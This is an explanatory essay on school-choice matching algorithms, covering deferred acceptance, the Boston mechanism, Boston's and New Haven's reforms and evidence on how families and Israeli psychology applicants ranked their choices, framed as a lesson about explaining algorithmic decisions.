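# Public trust in school-choice matching algorithms and what it shows about explaining AI decisions

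## How schools assign places by algorithm, and when honest ranking is safe

In school choice, families rank the public schools they would like for a child, and an education authority decides who goes where. Popular schools attract more applicants than they have seats, and because public schooling is free, the authority cannot ration places by price. Many cities and some whole countries instead use a matching algorithm, a fixed rule that assigns pupils to schools based on families' rankings and schools' priorities. Economists usually call such a rule a mechanism.

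David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the deferred acceptance algorithm in 1962, when American hospitals had already been using a closely related algorithm to hire junior doctors for about a decade. In *School Choice*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) found that the rules used in Boston, Columbus, Minneapolis and Seattle pushed parents into "very complicated admissions games", and proposed replacements under which no family could do better than to rank schools honestly. New York adopted a new mechanism in 2003, Boston voted for deferred acceptance in 2005, and other places followed. Yet many families distrust these algorithms or try to outwit them, even where doing so can't get them a better place.

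School-matching algorithms follow a rule that officials choose. The rule fits on a page, is not learned from data, and always gives the same assignment for the same inputs. Most AI decisions (decisions about a person that an AI system makes or largely shapes) are different, because the system is usually a model trained on past examples, and even its developers may be unable to state the rule it follows. School matching is therefore unusually easy to explain. When parents misunderstand it, or understand it and still object, the reason cannot be that a learned model is hard to interpret.

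### What goes in and what comes out

The system needs each family's ranking of schools, the number of seats at each school, and the order in which each school must take its applicants. Rules set most of that order in advance, and the part they set is called the school's priorities. In Boston, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez describe it, a school first took children who had a sibling there and lived in its walk zone, then other siblings, then other children from the walk zone, then everybody else. Elsewhere, priority may depend on grades or need. Priorities reflect public policy, so head teachers' preferences for particular children don't count.

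Groups this broad contain many ties, so the authority gives each child a lottery number, which randomly orders applicants who have equal priority. *Random Numbers in Admissions*, a guide from New York City's Department of Education, explains that everyone in a programme's first priority group gets an offer before anyone in the second, whatever their numbers, and that the number matters only when a group has more applicants than there are seats.

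An authority can draw one lottery number per child and use it at every school, or draw a separate one for each school. New York uses a single number. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that this tends to get more pupils into one of their top few schools. It also means that a child who draws a bad number has it at every school.

The algorithm assigns each pupil to one school or to none, and never gives a school more pupils than it has places.

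### One example, two mechanisms

Suppose that schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Ana and Ben both rank X first, then Y, then Z. Cal ranks Y, X, Z. Ben has an older sister at X, and Ana's lottery number beats Cal's, so X takes Ben before Ana before Cal. Ana and Cal live within walking distance of Y and Ben does not, so Y takes Ana before Cal before Ben. (The order at Z makes no difference to anything that follows.)

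The Boston mechanism is also called immediate acceptance because each seat it assigns is final. It considers pupils who ranked a school first before any others. In round one, Ana and Ben both apply to X, their first choice, and Ben gets the seat. Cal is the only applicant to Y and gets the seat there. In round two, Ana applies to Y. She has a better claim to it than Cal does, but the seat is already taken, so in round three she gets Z, her last choice.

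If Ana instead puts Y first, Y has two first-choice applicants, Ana and Cal, and takes Ana. Ben gets X as before, and Cal drops to Z. By pretending that Y is her favourite, Ana has moved from her last choice to her second. Two of the three pupils are recorded as getting their first choice, although Y is really Ana's second. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, suspect that the mechanism was popular with school districts partly because they could announce high first-choice figures.

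The only difference in deferred acceptance is that schools hold applicants provisionally and may replace them with higher-priority ones until no applications remain. Here is how it runs when everyone ranks schools honestly.

1. Ana and Ben apply to X, and Cal applies to Y. X holds Ben and rejects Ana. Y holds Cal.
2. Ana applies to Y. Y compares her with Cal, holds Ana and rejects Cal.
3. Cal applies to X. X compares Cal with Ben and keeps Ben.
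4. Cal applies to Z, which has an empty seat. Nobody has an application left to make, and the provisional places become final.

Ben has X, Ana has Y and Cal has Z. Ana got Y without pretending anything. Could she have got X? No, because Ben applies there first and X prefers him to her whatever she writes. Trying every complete ranking she might submit, while Ben and Cal stay honest, gives this:

| Ana submits | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
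|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z (honest) | Z | Y |
| X, Z, Y | Z | Z |
| Y, X, Z | Y | Y |
| Y, Z, X | Y | Y |
| Z first, in either order | Z | Z |

The columns differ only in the honest row. Deferred acceptance doesn't get Ana into any school that she couldn't have got into under the Boston mechanism, but it lets her get into Y without having to work out that she has no chance at X. Cal, who got Y under the Boston mechanism because Ana ranked honestly, loses that place under deferred acceptance.

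### Strategy-proofness

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no applicant can ever get a better place by submitting a ranking other than the true one. The formal version, which Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, state compactly, needs three letters. Let *P* be an applicant's true ranking, *Q* any other ranking the applicant might submit, and *R* the rankings that everyone else submits. Write *f*(*P*, *R*) for the school that the mechanism *f* then gives this applicant. The mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every applicant and every possible *P*, *Q* and *R*,

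*f*(*P*, *R*) is at least as good as *f*(*Q*, *R*), judged by *P*.

If the condition fails in even one situation, the mechanism is manipulable, meaning that a student could get a school they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The Boston mechanism is manipulable because the condition fails in Ana's case.

Because the condition holds for every possible *R*, a family need not guess what other families will do. Nor does it need to know its lottery number, because the condition holds for each draw separately. "At least as good" allows for ties, so misreporting (submitting a ranking that differs from one's true preferences) can be harmless. Ana, for example, gets Y under deferred acceptance whether she submits X, Y, Z or Y, X, Z. Misreporting can also hurt, as when she submits X, Z, Y and gets Z. Gonczarowski and his co-authors avoid the usual word "truthtelling" for honest ranking because they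 hold that a family that misreports has done nothing dishonest.

Deferred acceptance satisfies the condition partly because a failed application doesn't hurt a child's chances at schools lower on the list. When X rejects Ana and she turns to Y, she competes there by priority alone, on the same terms as children who ranked Y first. New York City DOE's *The Match* tells parents that if their first choice is impossible, the department tries the second "as if it were your first".

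A harder worry is that Ana's hopeless application to X might push another child out of X and into competition with her for Y. In this example, the three children's rankings stay the same, but X now gives priority to Cal, then Ana, then Ben, and Y to Ben, then Ana, then Cal. Ana applies to X and displaces Ben. Ben goes to Y and displaces Cal, who goes to X and displaces Ana. Ana then applies to Y, but Ben has priority there, so she ends at Z, apparently because she applied to X first. If she skips X and applies straight to Y, she displaces Cal, who goes to X and displaces Ben, who goes to Y and displaces Ana. She still ends at Z, because Ben reaches Y either way.

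Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that this guarantee holds for any number of pupils and schools, and Alvin Roth gave another proof in 1982. Neither proof is suitable for a school district's brochure. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas define precisely what counts as a slight rewording of the usual step-by-step description, and prove that no such rewording can make the guarantee obvious. A different description can make it obvious if it starts from the applicant's menu, which is the set of schools the applicant could get given everyone else's rankings and the priorities.

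Honest ranking is guaranteed to be safe only for applicants. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues point out that where schools choose their own pupils, no mechanism in this family can make it safe for the schools to rank pupils honestly. This did not matter in Boston, because the district set the priorities and the schools did not choose pupils.

### Stability and what it costs

Under the original priorities and the Boston mechanism, with everyone ranking honestly, Ana gets Z and Cal gets Y, even though Ana prefers Y and has higher priority there than Cal. Economists say that a pupil has justified envy when, as here, a school she prefers to her own has admitted somebody with lower priority there. An assignment is stable when nobody has justified envy (Che and colleagues add two minor conditions: no pupil gets a school she likes less than having no place at all, and no seat stays empty while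 somebody would prefer it to the place they have). Deferred acceptance always gives a stable assignment. Cal may envy Ana her place at Y, but his envy isn't justified because she has higher priority there. Gale and Shapley also proved that every pupil likes this assignment at least as much as any other stable one.

As a fairness standard, stability requires the authority to follow its own priorities, but it doesn't test whether having a sibling at the school or living in its walk zone ought to count. Where a lottery number has broken a tie, a child's envy of another child's place is "justified" only in the sense that the envious child drew the better number.

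Deferred acceptance can also leave pupils worse off than they need be. In the version of the example with changed priorities, Cal ended at X and Ben at Y, although each prefers the other's school. Deferred acceptance rules out a swap because Ana, who is at Z, has a better claim to X than Ben does. Blocking the swap doesn't help Ana, who stays at Z either way. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof alternative, would let Ben and Cal trade their priorities, but would leave Ana with justified envy. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez give a similar example and leave the choice between the two methods to policy makers. Top trading cycles is rarely used. New Orleans used it for a year and then switched to deferred acceptance. Che and colleagues say the method is rare partly because it is hard to explain to parents.

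At a public hearing in 2005, a Boston parent raised a different objection to deferred acceptance, saying that the new system "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize" (quoted by Che and colleagues). Theory gives this objection some support. A ranking conveys order but not strength of feeling, and under the Boston mechanism a family can show strength of feeling by what it risks. In a simple example, three pupils agree on which school is best, which is middling and which is worst, and each school has one seat and no priorities. Two pupils value the best school at 4 points and the middling one at 1, the third values them at 3 and 2, and all three value the worst at 0. Under deferred acceptance all three rank honestly, the lottery gives each an equal chance at each school, and each can expect 5/3 points. Under the Boston mechanism the third pupil does better to rank the middling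 school first and get it for certain, which is worth 2 points. The other two then compete only with each other for the best school, and a half chance of 4 points is also worth 2, so all three pupils can expect more than under deferred acceptance.

Che and colleagues advise against relying on this result. It comes from a special case with identical rankings and no priorities, and it assumes that parents work out the right strategy. The mechanism may also favour the well-off. If the third pupil has a decent private school to fall back on, gambling on the best school becomes attractive, which reduces the chances of two children who value it more.

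### Where the guarantee stops

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof when families may list every school they would accept, but many authorities cap the list. Under a two-school limit and the original priorities, if Cal honestly lists Y and X, both reject him and he has no school, while the seat at Z stays empty. He would have done better to list Y and Z. Haeringer and Klijn (2008), in *Constrained School Choice*, work through a similar case with four pupils and show that under a cap, no strategy is in general best regardless of what others do. At the time, New York allowed 12 choices out of about 500 programmes, and around a quarter of applicants used all 12, which suggests the cap was limiting their choices. Spain allowed 8 choices for university programmes and Hungary 4.

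When the number of schools a family can list is capped, the family still cannot lose by putting the schools it picks in their true order, as Haeringer and Klijn prove. It can treat the shortened list as its full preferences, so the usual guarantee for honest ranking applies. But a cap gives families a reason to be strategic about which schools to list. In a laboratory test reported in *Constrained School Choice*, Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn found that capped lists led more people to manipulate their rankings, mostly by adding a safety school. *When do Reforms meet fairness concerns in school admissions?* (2020) notes that caps also make assignments less stable, because a pupil who leaves out a school for fear of wasting a slot on the list may later find that it admitted someone with lower priority.

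In 2009, Chicago made admissions to its nine selective high schools less open to manipulation, though not strategy-proof. Until then, the city had used a Boston mechanism that prioritized applicants by test score and let them rank up to four schools. Officials noticed that high-scoring children were losing places because of how they had ordered their lists, so they changed the rule in the middle of an admissions round and let applicants rank again. Under the new rule, the district took pupils in order of score and gave each their highest-ranked school that still had places. This would have been strategy-proof without a cap on the number of choices, but the four-school limit stayed. Pathak compares the two rules in *Market Design in Education* and finds the old one more manipulable. By his definition, this means that somebody could gain by misreporting in every situation where somebody could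 under the new rule, and in at least one other situation.

Even with no cap, the guarantee assumes that a family already has preferences, and forming them takes work. Gould (2026), in *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'*, followed a New York mother who had toured 27 of the city's more than 400 high schools in six weeks. Her daughter had drawn a poor lottery number, and the mother had stopped asking what she wanted in a school and begun asking, "What schools can she get into?" This is consistent with the theorem. Tours take time, so it makes sense to focus on schools within reach, as long as the final list is in honest order.

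Under deferred acceptance, adding a school to the bottom of the list cannot harm a child's chances at the schools above it, and it lowers the non-placement risk, the chance of getting none of the schools on the list. How many schools a family needs to list depends on how many others want the same places, which families cannot work out in advance from the rule. *The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026), a guide for New York families, therefore covers how to gauge one's odds and why to build a balanced list. This is sound advice about which schools to include, but an anxious parent could take "balanced" as a hint to move the safer schools up, contrary to the instruction to rank in true order.

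### Understanding, believing, acting, trusting, accepting

A parent can follow the steps of deferred acceptance without seeing that they make honest ranking safe. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 542 people, some of whom learned the traditional description of the algorithm through a guided exercise. Of that group, 76% could then calculate their own result correctly on the first attempt. The group averaged 56% on a test of whether they understood strategy-proofness, the property that makes honest ranking safe, compared with 54% for people who had been told almost nothing about how the mechanism worked.

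A parent can also believe the guarantee without understanding how the algorithm works, for example by taking the education department's word for it. But being told about the guarantee doesn't ensure that applicants rank honestly. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found highly educated applicants misreporting their preferences after the organisers had told them in numerous ways that the mechanism was strategy-proof.

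The theorem does not establish that the operator can be trusted. A parent may accept the proof and still reasonably wonder whether the district ran the published rule, drew the lottery fairly and recorded the sibling correctly. When Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues tried to reproduce Boston's assignments from the district's own records, between 5.9% and 8.3% of them, depending on the grade, did not match. The researchers attributed the gaps to places that staff had assigned by hand, an inconsistent definition of a sibling and unwritten policies. They had the full data and long discussions with the staff, while a family has only its own list and result. Unless the authority publishes something more, such as each school's cutoff (the worst priority or lottery number that still won a seat), the family has little to check them against.

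Accepting the result as fair is different from all of these. In June 2005 testimony that Pathak reproduces, a leader of Boston's West Zone Parents Group accurately described the old mechanism's main defect, which was that it penalized families with poor lottery numbers who strategized badly or not at all. This parent understood the rule well and still wanted to keep it, saying "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources", meaning staff who would warn parents about risky lists. Cal's parents, under deferred acceptance, might understand their rule equally well, believe the guarantee, rank honestly, trust the district, and still think it wrong that a random number sent their child to Z.

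## Boston and New Haven, where the rules rewarded strategic ranking

Under the Boston mechanism, a popular school can fill up with children who ranked it first, so a family has to weigh how much it wants a school against how many other families will rank it first. Both parents and the school district in Boston knew this. The district's 2004 guide advised families who wanted a better chance at their first choice to consider less popular schools and to ask staff which ones were "underchosen".

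The West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer group in one of the city's three assignment zones, gave more precise advice. Its minutes from October 2003 describe two strategies. A family could find an undersubscribed school it liked and rank it first, or it could gamble on a popular school and put a less popular one second for safety. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* reproduces emails between members that show the work this took. In January 2005 one family planned to rank the Manning school first, because they lived in its walk zone, and the Philbrick second. They feared that the Philbrick had become so popular that it "might only be a good #1 selection". Another parent replied with a rough count of the siblings about to enter the Philbrick and of acquaintances who were ranking it first. This parent wrote that the previous year's figures suggested second place would be safe, but that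 only first-choice applicants had got in the year their own family applied.

These parents understood the rule well. Ranking schools was still hard because they had to predict other parents' lists while those parents were trying to predict theirs.

### The wasted second choice

The economists first met district staff in October 2003, after a *Boston Globe* article compared the city's mechanism unfavourably with the one that matches junior doctors to hospitals. Some staff doubted that parents ranked schools strategically. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and staff named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every family nearby ranked it first. Staff said of course not, because you can't get into the Lyndon without priority.

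The district still wanted proof from its own data and provided its application records. The analysis concentrates on 15,135 pupils who applied for 2001–02. A ranked list doesn't show a family's true preferences, so most strategic choices can't be detected in these records. The economists therefore looked for a choice that is a mistake whatever the family prefers, which is ranking an oversubscribed school second. A school is oversubscribed if more families rank it first than it has seats. It fills in the first round, so a family that ranks it second can't get in through that choice, and other families can take seats at the schools further down the list during the wasted round.

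Many families avoided this mistake. The Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. At the Quincy, another popular elementary school, the numbers were 187 and 35. At other schools in the same zones, the number of applicants fell much less between first and second choices. Families who applied to citywide schools were less careful. The Timilty, a citywide middle school with 263 seats, had 618 first-choice applicants, and another 536 families ranked it second, when they had no chance of a seat. The economists' explanation is that citywide schools had no neighbourhood parent group to pass the advice on.

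In all, 2,910 pupils (19%) ranked oversubscribed schools both first and second. Of these, 782 (27%) did not get a place at any school they listed, compared with 5% to 9% of all applicants, depending on the grade.

| Applicants to | Ranked two oversubscribed schools on top | Of these, unassigned | Would have got a listed school by dropping the second choice | Would have got one by dropping the first choice |
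|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 715 | 174 | 10 | 76 |
| Middle school | 1,412 | 404 | 7 | 153 |
| High school | 783 | 204 | 46 | 79 |
| All | 2,910 | 782 | 63 | 308 |

The 27% figure overstates the harm done by the mistake, because children who want two popular schools are more likely to miss out under any rule. The fourth column isolates the mistake's effect, which is small. If they had left out their second choice, 63 more pupils, most of them applying to high school, would have got a listed school. This is a lower bound, since it counts only the simplest correction. Dropping the first choice instead would have got 308 pupils a listed school, but some of those families may have wanted their first choice enough to accept the risk. By this time the economists were arguing for replacing the mechanism. They claimed only that some families strategized well, others made an avoidable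 error, and some of those who erred lost a place because of it, which the records support.

### Equal access

The argument that prevailed in Boston was about fairness between families. In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, told the School Committee that a strategy-proof mechanism "levels the playing field" because it does less harm to families who strategize badly or not at all. The committee voted for deferred acceptance that July. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues know of no earlier case in which a public authority treated strategy-proofness, a technical idea from game theory, as a matter of equal access.

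At a hearing in June, a parent who had gone through the process 12 times with four children said that dozens of other parents rang for advice and got angry when told, honestly, not to rank their favourite school first. Parents who never heard this advice fared worse, because they ranked a popular school, missed out on it, and had their children placed by staff. By this account, parents justifiably liked the mechanism less once they learned how it worked.

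The district also listed "transparency" among the benefits of the change, meaning that staff could give parents clear and simple advice about how to rank schools. Parents could use this advice without understanding the algorithm. Officials also hoped to learn from honest lists which schools families valued.

A practical worry was that parents would keep passing on the old advice for years. To estimate the effect, the economists ran the 2001–02 lists, including the strategic rankings, through deferred acceptance. Among elementary applicants, 73.7% got the school they had ranked first, compared with 77.9% under the Boston mechanism. A slow transition would therefore do little damage, although the district would have to report a slightly lower first-choice rate.

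Three years after the vote, Pathak and Sönmez turned the equal-access argument into a model in *Leveling the Playing Field*. In the model, sincere families always submit their true ranking, while sophisticated families submit whatever list serves them best, given everyone else's. Pathak and Sönmez looked for Nash equilibria, in which no sophisticated family could do better by changing its own list. Their central result is that, in equilibrium, the Boston mechanism produces the assignments that would be stable if sincere pupils had lost priority to sophisticated ones. A sincere child who misses her first choice may lose the seat at her second to a child with lower priority, as Ana did. In the equilibrium that pupils like best, every sophisticated pupil does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. Well-informed families therefore had a selfish reason to keep the old mechanism, as the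 leader of the West Zone group asked the city to do.

The model assumes that sophisticated families know exactly where they stand at each school, but real priorities are coarse and a lottery decides a great deal. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) prove "anything-goes" theorems for large markets of this kind, showing that many sincere pupils may prefer the Boston mechanism and many sophisticated ones may prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups even gain from being sincere if others know they are, presumably because rivals then avoid the schools these pupils will rank first. So theory alone can't show that sincere families lose in every city. The case that they lost in Boston rests on the wasted second choices and on what parents said.

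### Trading priorities

Top trading cycles was another strategy-proof mechanism on offer, alongside deferred acceptance. Every pupil points to their favourite school, and every school points to the pupil with the highest priority there. Following the arrows from pupil to school to pupil eventually leads to a loop. Each pupil in the loop gets a seat at the school they are pointing to, and the pupil and seat are removed. The remaining pupils and schools point again, and so on until no more seats can be assigned. In effect, a pupil with priority at a school she doesn't want can trade it for a place at one she does. No further swap could then help one pupil without hurting another, which deferred acceptance can't guarantee.

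Boston nearly adopted top trading cycles. A community task force recommended the algorithm in 2004, after more than a year of meetings with families, because it left more room for choice. District staff disagreed. Payzant granted that trades could help both children but argued that some priorities, such as the one for siblings, belong to a particular child at a particular school and "should not be traded away". The sibling priority exists so that siblings can attend the same school, and trading it for a seat elsewhere defeats that purpose. At a public meeting, the economists asked whether anyone would mind if two families swapped priorities and both got the school they wanted. At first nobody seemed to mind, but more people joined the discussion over the following weeks and months, and the district chose deferred acceptance.

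Deferred acceptance is also easier to explain to a disappointed parent. If another child got the seat, that child had a higher priority at the school or a better lottery number. Under top trading cycles, the other child may instead have had priority at a different school and traded it. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching*, suggest that hardly anyone uses top trading cycles, perhaps because there is no rigorous but simple account of what priorities do under it. They give a partial account by proving that, if each school had a single seat, no other mechanism that is both strategy-proof and efficient for pupils would produce strictly less justified envy than top trading cycles, though this does not hold when schools have more than one seat.

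New Orleans, the only place they know of that has used the method, adopted it in 2012 for OneApp, its joint application system for charter and traditional public schools. Officials dropped the method a year later, partly because of how it treated priorities. Families' doubts about OneApp went beyond the choice of algorithm. Education Next's *The New Orleans OneApp* reports that some residents misunderstood or distrusted the process. *A Technocratic Solution Meets a Nontechnical Problem* (Valant, Gross and Denice, 2015) describes the difficulty as turning a complicated matching process into "clear, believable directions".

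### How much a family wants a school

Boston gave up an advantage of its old mechanism when it made honest ranking safe. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroglu, Che and Yasuda, 2011), co-written by one of the economists who had advised the city, shows that the gain in the example of three pupils who agree about three schools holds more generally. When all families rank the schools in the same order and the schools have no priorities, every family's prospects before the lottery are at least as good under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance. More surprisingly, families who strategize poorly may also gain from the Boston mechanism.

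In that example, two keen pupils valued the best school at 4 points and the middling one at 1. If the third, less keen pupil ranked the middling school first, each of the three could expect 2 points, against 5/3 under deferred acceptance. A pupil who doesn't know how to strategize would rank honestly. If that is a keen pupil, each can still expect 2 points, because the honest list was already the right one. If it is the third pupil, all three submit the same list and each can expect 5/3, so nobody does worse than under deferred acceptance.

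Suppose instead that one keen pupil wrongly thinks the best school is out of reach and ranks the middling one first. She now competes for it with the third pupil, while the other keen pupil gets the best school unopposed. Whoever loses the draw for the middling school gets the worst one. The mistaken pupil can expect half a point, compared with 5/3 under deferred acceptance. The third pupil's expected score drops from 2 points to 1, even though she made no mistake.

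Troyan points out that the models favourable to the Boston mechanism also assume that families know little about one another's preferences or the final order of applicants at each school. Boston did not fit the special case, because it had sibling and walk-zone priorities and its families did not all want the same schools.

Neal and Root (2023), in *The Provision of Information and Incentives in School Assignment Mechanisms*, accept that strategic ranking lets families signal how much they want a school. But they contrast this with the view of Parag Pathak, an economist who has advised many school districts, that "transparency is paramount". They take him to mean that all families know they need only report their true preferences, and can expect one final assignment that respects the published priorities. Systems that invite strategy burden families, may erode trust, and can favour those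 with more resources.

### What New Haven families believed

Economists who compared the two mechanisms had usually assumed that families knew their chances of admission or misjudged them in some specified way. For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (2020), Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman asked families what they thought their chances were.

New Haven, Connecticut, is a mostly low-income district. Pupils entering ninth grade could list up to four of its 12 high schools, and anyone who got none of them could attend a neighbourhood school. In 2017 the district used the Boston mechanism, which the researchers represent with scores. Each school's seats went to the applicants with the lowest scores.

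score = priority + 2 × rank + lottery draw

Priority was 1 for a child with a sibling at the school and 2 for everyone else. Rank was the school's position on the child's list, and the lottery draw was a random number between 0 and 1. Lower scores won. A child without a sibling at the school who ranked it first scored between 4 and 5, and so always beat a child with a sibling there who ranked it second and scored between 5 and 6. Deferred acceptance removes rank from the score. When rank counted, listing a school below first was worth little. In 2017, 59% of participants got their first choice, 7% got their second, nobody got their third or fourth, and the rest got no school of choice.

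The researchers conducted home interviews with the parents or guardians of 417 pupils, 120 after the 2015 round and 297 after the 2017 round. In 2015 sibling priority had counted for more than rank, but few applicants had a sibling at a school they listed, and in simulations switching between the two rules changed only about 1% of placements. The researchers waited until summer, when families knew their results, so that the questions could not influence anyone's application. Families therefore had to answer from memory, and 72% of applicants correctly recalled the school they had ranked first. The findings were much the same for this group.

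Respondents estimated their child's chance of getting into the first school on each of two hypothetical lists, and into the second school if the first rejected the child. The researchers compared these estimates with chances they had calculated by running the mechanism on 200 resampled groups of applicants. The calculated chances closely matched real placements, so families probably didn't know something the researchers had missed.

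Families' estimates of their admission chances were off by 37 percentage points on average. They underestimated their chances at first-ranked schools by an average of 12 points and overestimated their chances at second-ranked schools by 30. Real chances were much lower at second-ranked schools than at first-ranked ones, but families' estimates were nearly the same for both. Many evidently didn't know that rank mattered. The survey asked whether a pupil who misses her first choice has a worse chance at her second than if she had ranked it first. Only 21% answered correctly, compared with the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Yet only 5% of respondents described the process as difficult.

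Official information doesn't seem to have helped. In the survey, 89% of households had used an official source, such as a school visit, the catalogue or a counsellor, but they were not noticeably more accurate than the rest. Only 3.4% of respondents, about 14 people, correctly answered both this question and another about the order of priority groups. They were less optimistic than the others, but their average error was about the same size. This group is too small to show much, but the result makes sense because someone who knows the rule still has to guess how many other families will rank a school first.

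These results complicate the equal-access argument. Boston's reformers thought informed families were taking seats from uninformed ones. In New Haven hardly anyone was informed, and respondents from the least poor neighbourhoods knew no more about the effect of rank than the rest (20% answered correctly, against 21%, though only 55 respondents came from the least poor group). The mistakes that all kinds of families made are a stronger reason to change the mechanism there than unequal access.

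### Acting on wrong beliefs

About a third of New Haven applicants (32%) ranked strategically, putting a school first that was not their favourite. Some of this reflected how strongly families preferred their favourite school, which defenders of the Boston mechanism think rankings should express. In 2017 the researchers asked respondents whether they would give up a guaranteed place at their second-favourite school for a chance at their favourite, with a place at the neighbourhood school if they lost. Among applicants who turned down every gamble, 39% had ranked another school above their favourite, compared with 24% of those who would accept at least one.

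Almost half of these strategic applicants misjudged the odds. The school they ranked first was harder to get into than their favourite.

Families' beliefs about their chances of admission predicted how they ranked schools. Among people with the same real chance of getting into their favourite school, the most confident quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to rank it first than the least confident quarter. The real chance made no detectable difference among people with the same belief. This comparison is not an experiment, and only 164 respondents gave usable answers. Families who badly want a school may also convince themselves that they will get in. Kapor and colleagues therefore call the evidence strongly suggestive rather than definitive.

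New Haven's application lists also gave officials a distorted picture of demand, as Boston's staff had suspected their own lists did. Co-op Arts was the favourite school of 19% of the families surveyed but came first on only 11% of applications. Engineering & Science was the favourite of 11% but came first on 22% of applications.

### The cost of the errors

To put a value on the mistakes, the researchers built a model in which each family chooses the list that looks best given its beliefs, right or wrong. They fitted the model to the survey answers and the district's records, then calculated how satisfied families would be under other rules. They measured satisfaction in miles of travel, so a gain of one mile is worth as much to a family as a trip to school that is one mile shorter.

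Given the beliefs families actually held, a switch to deferred acceptance with honest ranking would be worth 3.9 miles to the average household, or 27% of what families were gaining from school choice. The researchers then repeated the analysis as an economist without a survey would have, assuming that every family knew its true chances of admission. Under that assumption, the switch appeared to leave the average household worse off by 1.8 miles. An economist who made it would read a mistaken list as a well-judged one and infer preferences that made the old mechanism look good.

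The sizes in miles depend heavily on how the model treats the decisions to apply and to enrol. In a simpler version, the gain was 0.9 miles and the apparent loss was 0.2. The reversal still appeared, and the gain was a similar share of what families got from choice (32%). About 40% of households would gain from the switch, 30% would notice no difference, and roughly 30% would be worse off. Some of those worse off would be families with accurate beliefs who had been benefiting from other people's errors.

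Keeping the Boston mechanism and teaching families to use it would have matched deferred acceptance only if the teaching had removed almost all their errors about their chances of admission. A leaflet could not do that, because a family's chances depend on what other applicants do that year. If every family had known its true chances, the old mechanism would have beaten deferred acceptance, but only by the equivalent of about half a mile of travel. Teaching families how rank affected their chances, while leaving their other errors in place, would have captured about 40% of the possible gain.

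New Haven adopted deferred acceptance in 2019. Microeconomic Insights' *Research lessons for practical school choice policy*, a summary by the researchers, credits their findings with the change. Under deferred acceptance, families don't need to estimate their chances when ranking schools, but they have to know about the new rule and change their lists. With lists still capped at four schools, the gain in the model was about 3.5 miles if everyone ranked honestly and 1.9 miles if half the families kept submitting their old lists. If all families kept their old lists, the gain was 0.4 miles, too small to distinguish from zero.

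## Informed applicants who misreport when honesty is safe

Few families in New Haven knew how their mechanism worked, so their mistakes are not very surprising. Applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel provide a harder test of strategy-proofness, because they were educated, had a lot at stake, and the organisers had told them many times that it was safe to rank honestly. Among those whose lists could reveal one particular mistake, about a fifth made it.

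### Turning down a scholarship

In Israel, therapists need a master's degree in clinical psychology. Until 2014, departments phoned applicants with offers in three rounds, and an applicant hoping for a better offer had to accept the current one or risk losing it. The departments then unanimously agreed to adopt a version of deferred acceptance. Hassidim and colleagues, two of whom had proposed the new system, examined the lists that applicants submitted in its first two years.

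As in Boston, the lists didn't show what applicants really wanted, but the Israeli system made it possible to identify likely misreporting. Several programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately, so they could put other programmes between them. Hardly anyone would rather attend a programme without a scholarship than with one. The scholarships were prestigious, carried no obligations, and paid from about a year's tuition to slightly more than the country's median salary. The organisers also promised to keep the lists secret, so nobody had to worry about looking greedy. An applicant who ranked the unfunded version above the funded one, or listed only the unfunded one, was almost certainly misreporting.

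Every email and letter about the match advised applicants to submit their true preferences and warned that a false list could only hurt them. The website's FAQ repeated this. Administrators replied to hundreds of emails and sent anyone who asked about the mechanism a careful explanation and a link to a recorded lecture. Applicants could make their lists as long as they liked, and a pop-up alert appeared if they listed only one version of a programme.

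Even so, of the 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded places, 137 (19.5%) contained the mistake. Applicants left out the funded version on 68 lists and ranked it below the unfunded one on 73; four lists contained both errors. The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, since nobody can detect an applicant who put a less-liked programme first.

Trouble with the website doesn't seem to explain the result. In a telephone survey after the 2015 match, fewer than 4% of those who had made the mistake mentioned a technical problem. A principled dislike of scholarships doesn't seem to explain it either. Among 289 lists that included both funded and unfunded places at several programmes, 24 put the funded place first at one programme but not at another.

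Weaker applicants made the mistake more often. Applicants whom no programme would admit were more than twice as likely as the rest to do so, and people who reported lower admissions exam scores were also more likely to. Weaker applicants may have found the system harder to reason about, or they may have misreported because they expected rejection, but the match data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

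Hassidim and his co-authors reanalysed a laboratory experiment by the economist Shengwu Li. Groups of four students ranked four cash prizes worth up to $1.25. Before ranking, each student saw their own random priority score between 1 and 10. The student with the highest score received the top prize on their list, the next student received their highest-listed prize among those left, and so on. (Deferred acceptance gives the same result when every school ranks applicants in the same order.) Listing the prizes by value is always best, though the experimenter didn't point this out. Students misordered 29% of the lists, and those with a score of 1 were about 37 percentage points more likely to do so than those with a score of 10. Because the scores were random, ability can't explain the gap. Poor prospects alone made students more likely to misreport, at least when the prizes were small and nobody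 had given them advice.

### Future doctors

Israel's system was new, and applicants might have learned to trust it over time. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to hospital training posts, has used forms of deferred acceptance since the early 1950s. Modifications to its version make it not quite strategy-proof, but in simulations covering five years, at most nine of at least 20,000 applicants a year could have gained by misreporting.

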